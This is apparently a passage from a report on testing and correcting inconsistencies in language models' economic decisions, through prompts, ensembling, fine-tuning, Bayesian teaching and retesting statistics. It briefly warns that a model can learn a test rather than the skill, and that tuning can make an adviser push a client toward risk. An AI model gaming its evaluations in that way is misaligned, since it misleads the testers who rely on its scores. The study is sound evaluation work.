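Agreeing with people as often as they agree with each other is a fairly easy test to pass. If 70% of people prefer one of two lives, two randomly chosen people will agree 58% of the time, while a model that always picks the majority's choice will agree with 70% of people. It would be useful for predicting the popular option but would be wrong about the other 30%. The study also used hypothetical choices, so nobody had to fill in a form or meet a deadline.

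None of these studies uses a model from 2026 to repeat Liu and colleagues' comparison. But Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models tend to maximise average payoffs, which suggests that the problem will persist unless the prompt or training corrects it.

### Simulated markets and committees

Excessive rationality may matter less when an analyst studies a market rule that would affect even rational traders. Caleb Maresca simulated such a case in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Someone who pays 50 cents for a contract worth 60 cents expects to gain 10 cents, whether the market settles tomorrow or in five years. She could earn more elsewhere over five years, so she may not trade.

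Maresca's LLM traders had medium or high risk tolerance. They traded in markets that settled in four days or two years, with or without interest on their holdings.

| Market | Share of wealth invested |
|---|---|
| Four days, no interest | 74.9% |
| Two years, no interest | 16.9% |
| Two years, with interest | 61.6% |

The longer wait added a pricing bias of only 0.72 percentage points, compared with 4.7 to 10.9 points in a study of real markets. Interest removed about 83% of the effect on accuracy. Maresca suggests that earlier research may have overstated the problem. Alternatively, the simulated traders may have corrected prices better than people do. Maresca cites one study in which LLM traders produced smaller price bubbles than people, and another in which they showed human-like limits to rationality. The finding that interest encourages trading is therefore more convincing than the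 exact size of the bias.

The members of a simulated central-bank committee may all run on the same model, so they may make the same mistakes. If nine members each have a 70% chance of making the right decision, the majority will be right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. An analyst should check how often the simulated members disagree and compare their votes with real votes cast after the model's training data ends.

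### A subsidy that people put off claiming

Suppose a government offers insulation grants to 100,000 households. Each household would pay £60 to avoid the evening of paperwork, and the grant is worth £100 to 80,000 of them and nothing to the rest. If the simulated households never procrastinate, those 80,000 apply, because the grant is worth more to them than avoiding the paperwork.

Suppose half of those 80,000 households give costs and benefits after today only 70% of their full weight. Applying today is worth 0.7 × 100 − 60 = £10. Applying tomorrow seems to be worth 0.7 × (100 − 60) = £28, so they wait. They face the same comparison the next day and wait again. On the last day, they can no longer put it off, and those who remember the deadline apply.

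If 60% of the procrastinators forget, 24,000 households miss out and only 56,000 apply. The simulated uptake of 80,000 is then about 43% too high. If each grant costs £500, the government sets aside £40 million but spends £28 million.

The simulation could also lead the government to choose the wrong design. Suppose the government could enrol households automatically for an extra £5 million in administration. In the simulation, this would add no households, because everyone who would benefit already applies. In reality, it would reach another 24,000 households, at an administrative cost of about £208 each.

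Telling every simulated household to procrastinate would replace one assumption with another. The analyst needs data from real people, such as application dates from an earlier scheme, to estimate how many procrastinate and how many forget. She can then mix the two kinds of simulated households in those proportions, much as Horton and colleagues mixed their players.

### Checks for recommendations and forecasts

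An analyst who asks a model for a policy recommendation should describe the same policy in several ways, such as a grant, a tax cut and a lower price. She should also vary which option she presents as the current policy and whether she asks the model to act as an official or an adviser. If the recommendation changes even though the payments and the people affected stay the same, she shouldn't rely on it without finding out why.

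The analyst should then swap which group gains more. Suppose one design pays renters £300 and homeowners £100, and the other pays both groups £180. If the model recommends the unequal design in 70 of 100 runs, but in only 20 of 100 when homeowners get £300 and renters get £100, it is favouring renters. That could be justified if renters are poorer, so she should repeat the test, telling the model that both groups have the same stated income.

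The best way to test a model's forecasts is to use a past policy whose results came out after the model's training data ends, because the model can't have memorised them. The analyst should turn off web search and give the model only what officials knew when they launched the policy. She should also compare the model's forecast with a simple one, such as assuming the same uptake as the last similar scheme.

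Suppose a model predicts uptake of 80%, 65% and 70% for three past schemes, and actual uptake was 55%, 42% and 49%. The model overestimated uptake by an average of 23 percentage points but ranked the schemes correctly, so it may be more useful for comparing designs than for setting a budget. Three schemes are a small sample, so an analyst should try a new scheme on a small group of real households before committing much money to it.

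## Reducing inconsistencies and retesting

A tester who finds a fault can change the prompt, change how the system uses the model's answers, or change the model itself. Changing the prompt takes the least effort and training the model takes the most, so she should usually try the remedies in that order.

### Changing the prompt

Bini and colleagues added one sentence before their questions, telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. This raised the average share of rational answers across their twelve non-reasoning models by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions, though the gain on beliefs was only marginally significant. Telling the models to act as ordinary retail investors lowered the share on preference questions by 3.9 points.

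On three questions about risk, Bini and colleagues added a four-step procedure to the instructions, but it worked no better than the single sentence. The steps were to list the final wealth each option could produce, find the utility of each amount, weight it by its probability, and add up the results. The answer format put the choice before the explanation, so the models may have picked an option before working through the steps.

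Bini and colleagues also gave the models a summary of prospect theory and an instruction to avoid the mistakes it describes. Rational answers fell by about 29 points and human-like answers rose by about 20. They attribute this to information overload. The summary may also have led the models to reproduce people's published answers, much as naming Asch's experiment led gpt-oss-120B to conform.

Turning on reasoning often improves choices between simple gambles much more than these prompts did, but it costs more and doesn't remove every bias.

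### Combining several answers

A system can show the model the options in both orders and act only if the model picks the same one both times. The seven open-weight models Buchanan and Foster tested, answering without reasoning, would have failed this check on 42% of near-ties, 14% of ordinary trade-offs between risk and return, and none of the clear choices. The second call therefore mostly flags choices where the model has only a weak preference, and the system can pass those to a person.

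Averaging over wordings is harder to justify, because no wording is the correct one. Ministral 3 8B, for example, penalised risk more than twice as heavily with Buchanan and Foster's standard prompt as with either of their other two. A majority vote across wordings would give a steady answer, but that answer might not suit the client.

When different wordings produce different rankings, a majority vote can also create cycles, even if each ranking is consistent. Averaging each option's scores across the wordings avoids cycles because the averages form a single ranking.

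### Passing the calculation to a program

Models can also supply the inputs to a calculation and leave the choice to a program. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had models recommend one of three flights to a simulated user in each of five rounds, and told them after each round which flight the user preferred. The user's tastes in departure time, duration, stops and price never changed, so a good assistant should have improved. Yet after five rounds, three small non-reasoning models were right 37% to 38% of the time, barely better than chance.

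The researchers then asked the models to rate the user's preferences on a scale from 1 to 5, and had a program work out the best flight from the ratings. This generally produced better recommendations than asking the models to recommend a flight directly.

For portfolios, the model could read the returns and risks from a document, and a program could apply the client's utility function. The program has no position bias and can't produce a preference cycle if the inputs stay the same, so the tester only has to check the inputs. But someone has to write the utility function, which is difficult for a task such as choosing a shirt from written descriptions.

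### Training a model to a chosen risk attitude

Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a model's internal parameters using chosen examples. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on thousands of portfolio choices to give it a chosen penalty on risk, $\beta^*$. For each pair, they calculated how far the score of "A" should exceed the score of "B":

$$\Delta z^* = \kappa(\Delta m - \beta^* \Delta R)$$

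Here $\Delta m$ is the difference in expected return, $\Delta R$ is the difference in the risk measure, and $\kappa$ sets how decisive the model should be. Training moved the actual gaps towards these targets and took less than an hour for one version and about two and a half hours for the other. The table shows results on portfolio pairs not in the training data.

| | Untuned | Target 0.0001 | Target 0.0045 |
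|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated penalty on risk | 0.0091 | 0.000087 | 0.004560 |
| Standard error | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.000017 |
| Transitivity | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |

Both estimates miss their targets by about four of Buchanan and Foster's own standard errors, although they state that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals. The misses make little practical difference. The choice between a portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation and one with an 8% return and a 30% standard deviation flips at a penalty of about 0.0036. As intended, the nearly risk-neutral version favours the riskier portfolio and the more cautious version favours the safer one.

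Training on the target gaps alone produced nearly the right risk attitudes, but adding a clearly worse third portfolio changed the odds between the original two so much that the two versions scored only 0.355 and 0.587 on independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster therefore added penalties for this fault, position bias and cycles, which raised the scores to 0.948 and 0.800.

The second score is still below the untuned model's 0.920, but it mostly reflects weak preferences. In terms of expected return, the third portfolio shifts the tuned versions' valuations by only about 0.1 and 0.6 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for the untuned model. However, the extra penalties reduced transitivity in the more cautious version from 0.999 to 0.958, with cycles in five of 120 sets of three portfolios.

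### Training on a Bayesian program's guesses

Qiu and colleagues trained their three models to imitate the guesses of a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly to the user's choices. For comparison, they trained other copies on the correct answers. Each cell lists the final-round accuracy of the original model, the copy trained on correct answers and the copy trained on the program's guesses.

| Model | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
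|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% / 61% / 76% | 37% / 53% / 66% | 54% / 61% / 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% / 62% / 75% | 41% / 56% / 65% | 59% / 63% / 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% / 53% / 68% | 36% / 48% / 59% | 43% / 66% / 69% |

The program reached 81% on flights. Its guesses were often wrong in the early rounds, yet training on them worked better than training on the correct answers. This is probably because early evidence fits many different users, so the correct answer depends on information the model doesn't have, while the program's guess is the best one the evidence supports.

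The gains were less clear when 500 real people played the user. Their choices didn't always match their stated preferences, which made the choices harder to predict. The untrained models also did well, probably by defaulting to common preferences, such as for cheap flights. Models trained on the program's guesses outperformed the untrained ones in only some model families.

A model could learn to give the program's answers without forming similar beliefs. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, looked for such beliefs inside the trained versions of Gemma. The version trained on guesses agreed with the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. Shuffling the evidence made no significant difference, as Bayes' rule requires.

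Tsvilodub and colleagues then used probes, simple formulas fitted to estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered the program's beliefs about the user more accurately from the version trained on guesses. Copying that version's internal beliefs into the other version improved its recommendations, but did not make them as good. Training on guesses therefore seems to have changed both the model's beliefs and how it uses them. The evidence that the beliefs drive the recommendations is only partial, because no single layer or token accounted for the effect.

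### Penalties and control vectors

Andrews proposes training models against violations of the axioms directly. The developer would generate budget problems, collect the model's choices, and add a penalty to the usual training objective:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{usual loss} + \lambda\,(1 - \text{CCEI})$$

The weight $\lambda$ determines how much consistency counts. Similar penalties would cover accepting Dutch books and making choices that no single set of beliefs explains. A second model could search for problems that expose violations, which would include contradictory answers to paraphrases of the same problem. Nobody has reported testing these penalties.

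Related methods have worked. Andrews cites research by Kim and colleagues, who reduced unjustified drift in models' predictions by training the models to be consistent with themselves. Chandak and colleagues rewarded models for accurate forecasts and found that contradictions between forecasts also became less common, although the training did not target them.

Control vectors change a model's behaviour without retraining it. A developer finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as selfishness, then adds a multiple of it while the model runs. This requires access to the model's internals. Cook and colleagues found that control vectors moved the open-weight models they tested towards maximising their own payoff when dividing money, and were more reliable than personas. Steering the models this way was less effective in the job-search problem, where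 each decision depends on later ones. A company that steers a model on one-off choices should therefore test it separately on tasks with linked decisions.

### What a better score can hide

A model can learn the test instead of the underlying skill. Buchanan and Foster's penalties target almost the same properties as their tests, and the test portfolios fall within the range of the training portfolios. So the results show that the model can handle new portfolios, but not that its general attitude to risk has changed. A tester could offer the nearly risk-neutral version a choice between £50 for certain and a 50% chance of £110. If it takes the £50, the training probably didn't carry over to this kind of choice.

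Tasks held back from training can expose such problems within one domain. If Buchanan and Foster had measured only risk aversion after training on the target gaps, they would have missed the effect of the third portfolio. The tester should therefore keep at least one type of question out of training, as well as some examples of each type she trains on.

Testing a model in a domain it wasn't trained on is a stronger check. On average, training on the Bayesian program's guesses about flights raised accuracy by 36 points on flights, 25 on hotels and 19 on web shopping. A model that had only memorised answers about flights would have gained nothing on the other two. The gain on web shopping is more convincing than the gain on hotels, because the hotel task has almost the same structure as the flight task.

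Penalties can also reward a model for being consistent without choosing well. For example, a model that always splits its budget equally would bring Andrews's penalty to zero. The tester should check that the model's choices still respond to prices and to the client's needs.

Training can make a model pursue a bad goal more consistently. Suppose a broker earns more from risky funds and fine-tunes its Llama adviser to apply a risk penalty of 0.0001. By Buchanan and Foster's estimates, the untuned model would choose the portfolio with the 8% return and 30% standard deviation over the safer one about 46% of the time, and the tuned model would do so about 95% of the time. The tuned model would score better on consistency but give a cautious client worse advice.

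Finally, training may remove caution that the principal wants. For example, a hospital may prefer a supplier with a known failure rate to a new one with no record. Training with a penalty based on expected utility would tend to remove this preference, called ambiguity aversion. The developer can use a penalty that allows for ambiguity aversion, and the tester can compare the model's choices between options with known and unknown probabilities before and after training.

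### Retesting after a change

The tester should repeat the tests whenever the model version, prompt, tools or reasoning setting changes:

1. Save the old version's exact name, prompt, settings, scenarios and raw answers.
2. Before running the new version, write down the highest violation rate the principal will accept.
3. Run both versions on the same scenarios, with the options in both orders. If the old version is no longer available, use its saved answers.
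4. Add scenarios that nobody has used for training or for adjusting the prompt, including some from a second domain.
5. Check again that the model follows the principal's goals, attitude to risk and stated costs.
6. Replace any scenario that someone later uses to fix a fault.

Suppose the old version violates an axiom in 5% of scenarios and the tester wants to know whether the new one does so in 10%. If she tests each version on a separate set of scenarios, the number she needs per version is

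$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.1375}{0.0025} \approx 432$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Testing both versions on the same scenarios usually reduces the number needed. If the new version also fails half the scenarios that the old version fails, about 306 scenarios are enough. Comparing the new version with a fixed limit of 5%, rather than another measured rate, requires about 185.

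Each trial must use a different scenario. Suppose the tester instead runs 20 scenarios 22 times each, for 440 answers. If the model nearly always responds to a given scenario in the same way, a failure rate of 5% means that it fails one scenario and a rate of 10% means that it fails two. The two rates then differ by only one scenario, and more repetitions won't change that. Changing only the prices in one template has a similar problem if the template's wording causes the failure, so she should write many templates.

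The mix of easy and close choices should also stay the same between tests, because a harder mix could make a model look worse. Based on Buchanan and Foster's data, an option's position would determine 7% of choices in a test split equally between clear choices and ordinary trade-offs, but 28% in one split equally between ordinary trade-offs and near-ties.

A small test with no violations is weak evidence of safety. A model that fails 5% of scenarios has about a 5% chance of passing 60 in a row. If the principal can accept a failure rate of at most 1%, the tester needs about 300 scenarios without a violation for the same confidence.
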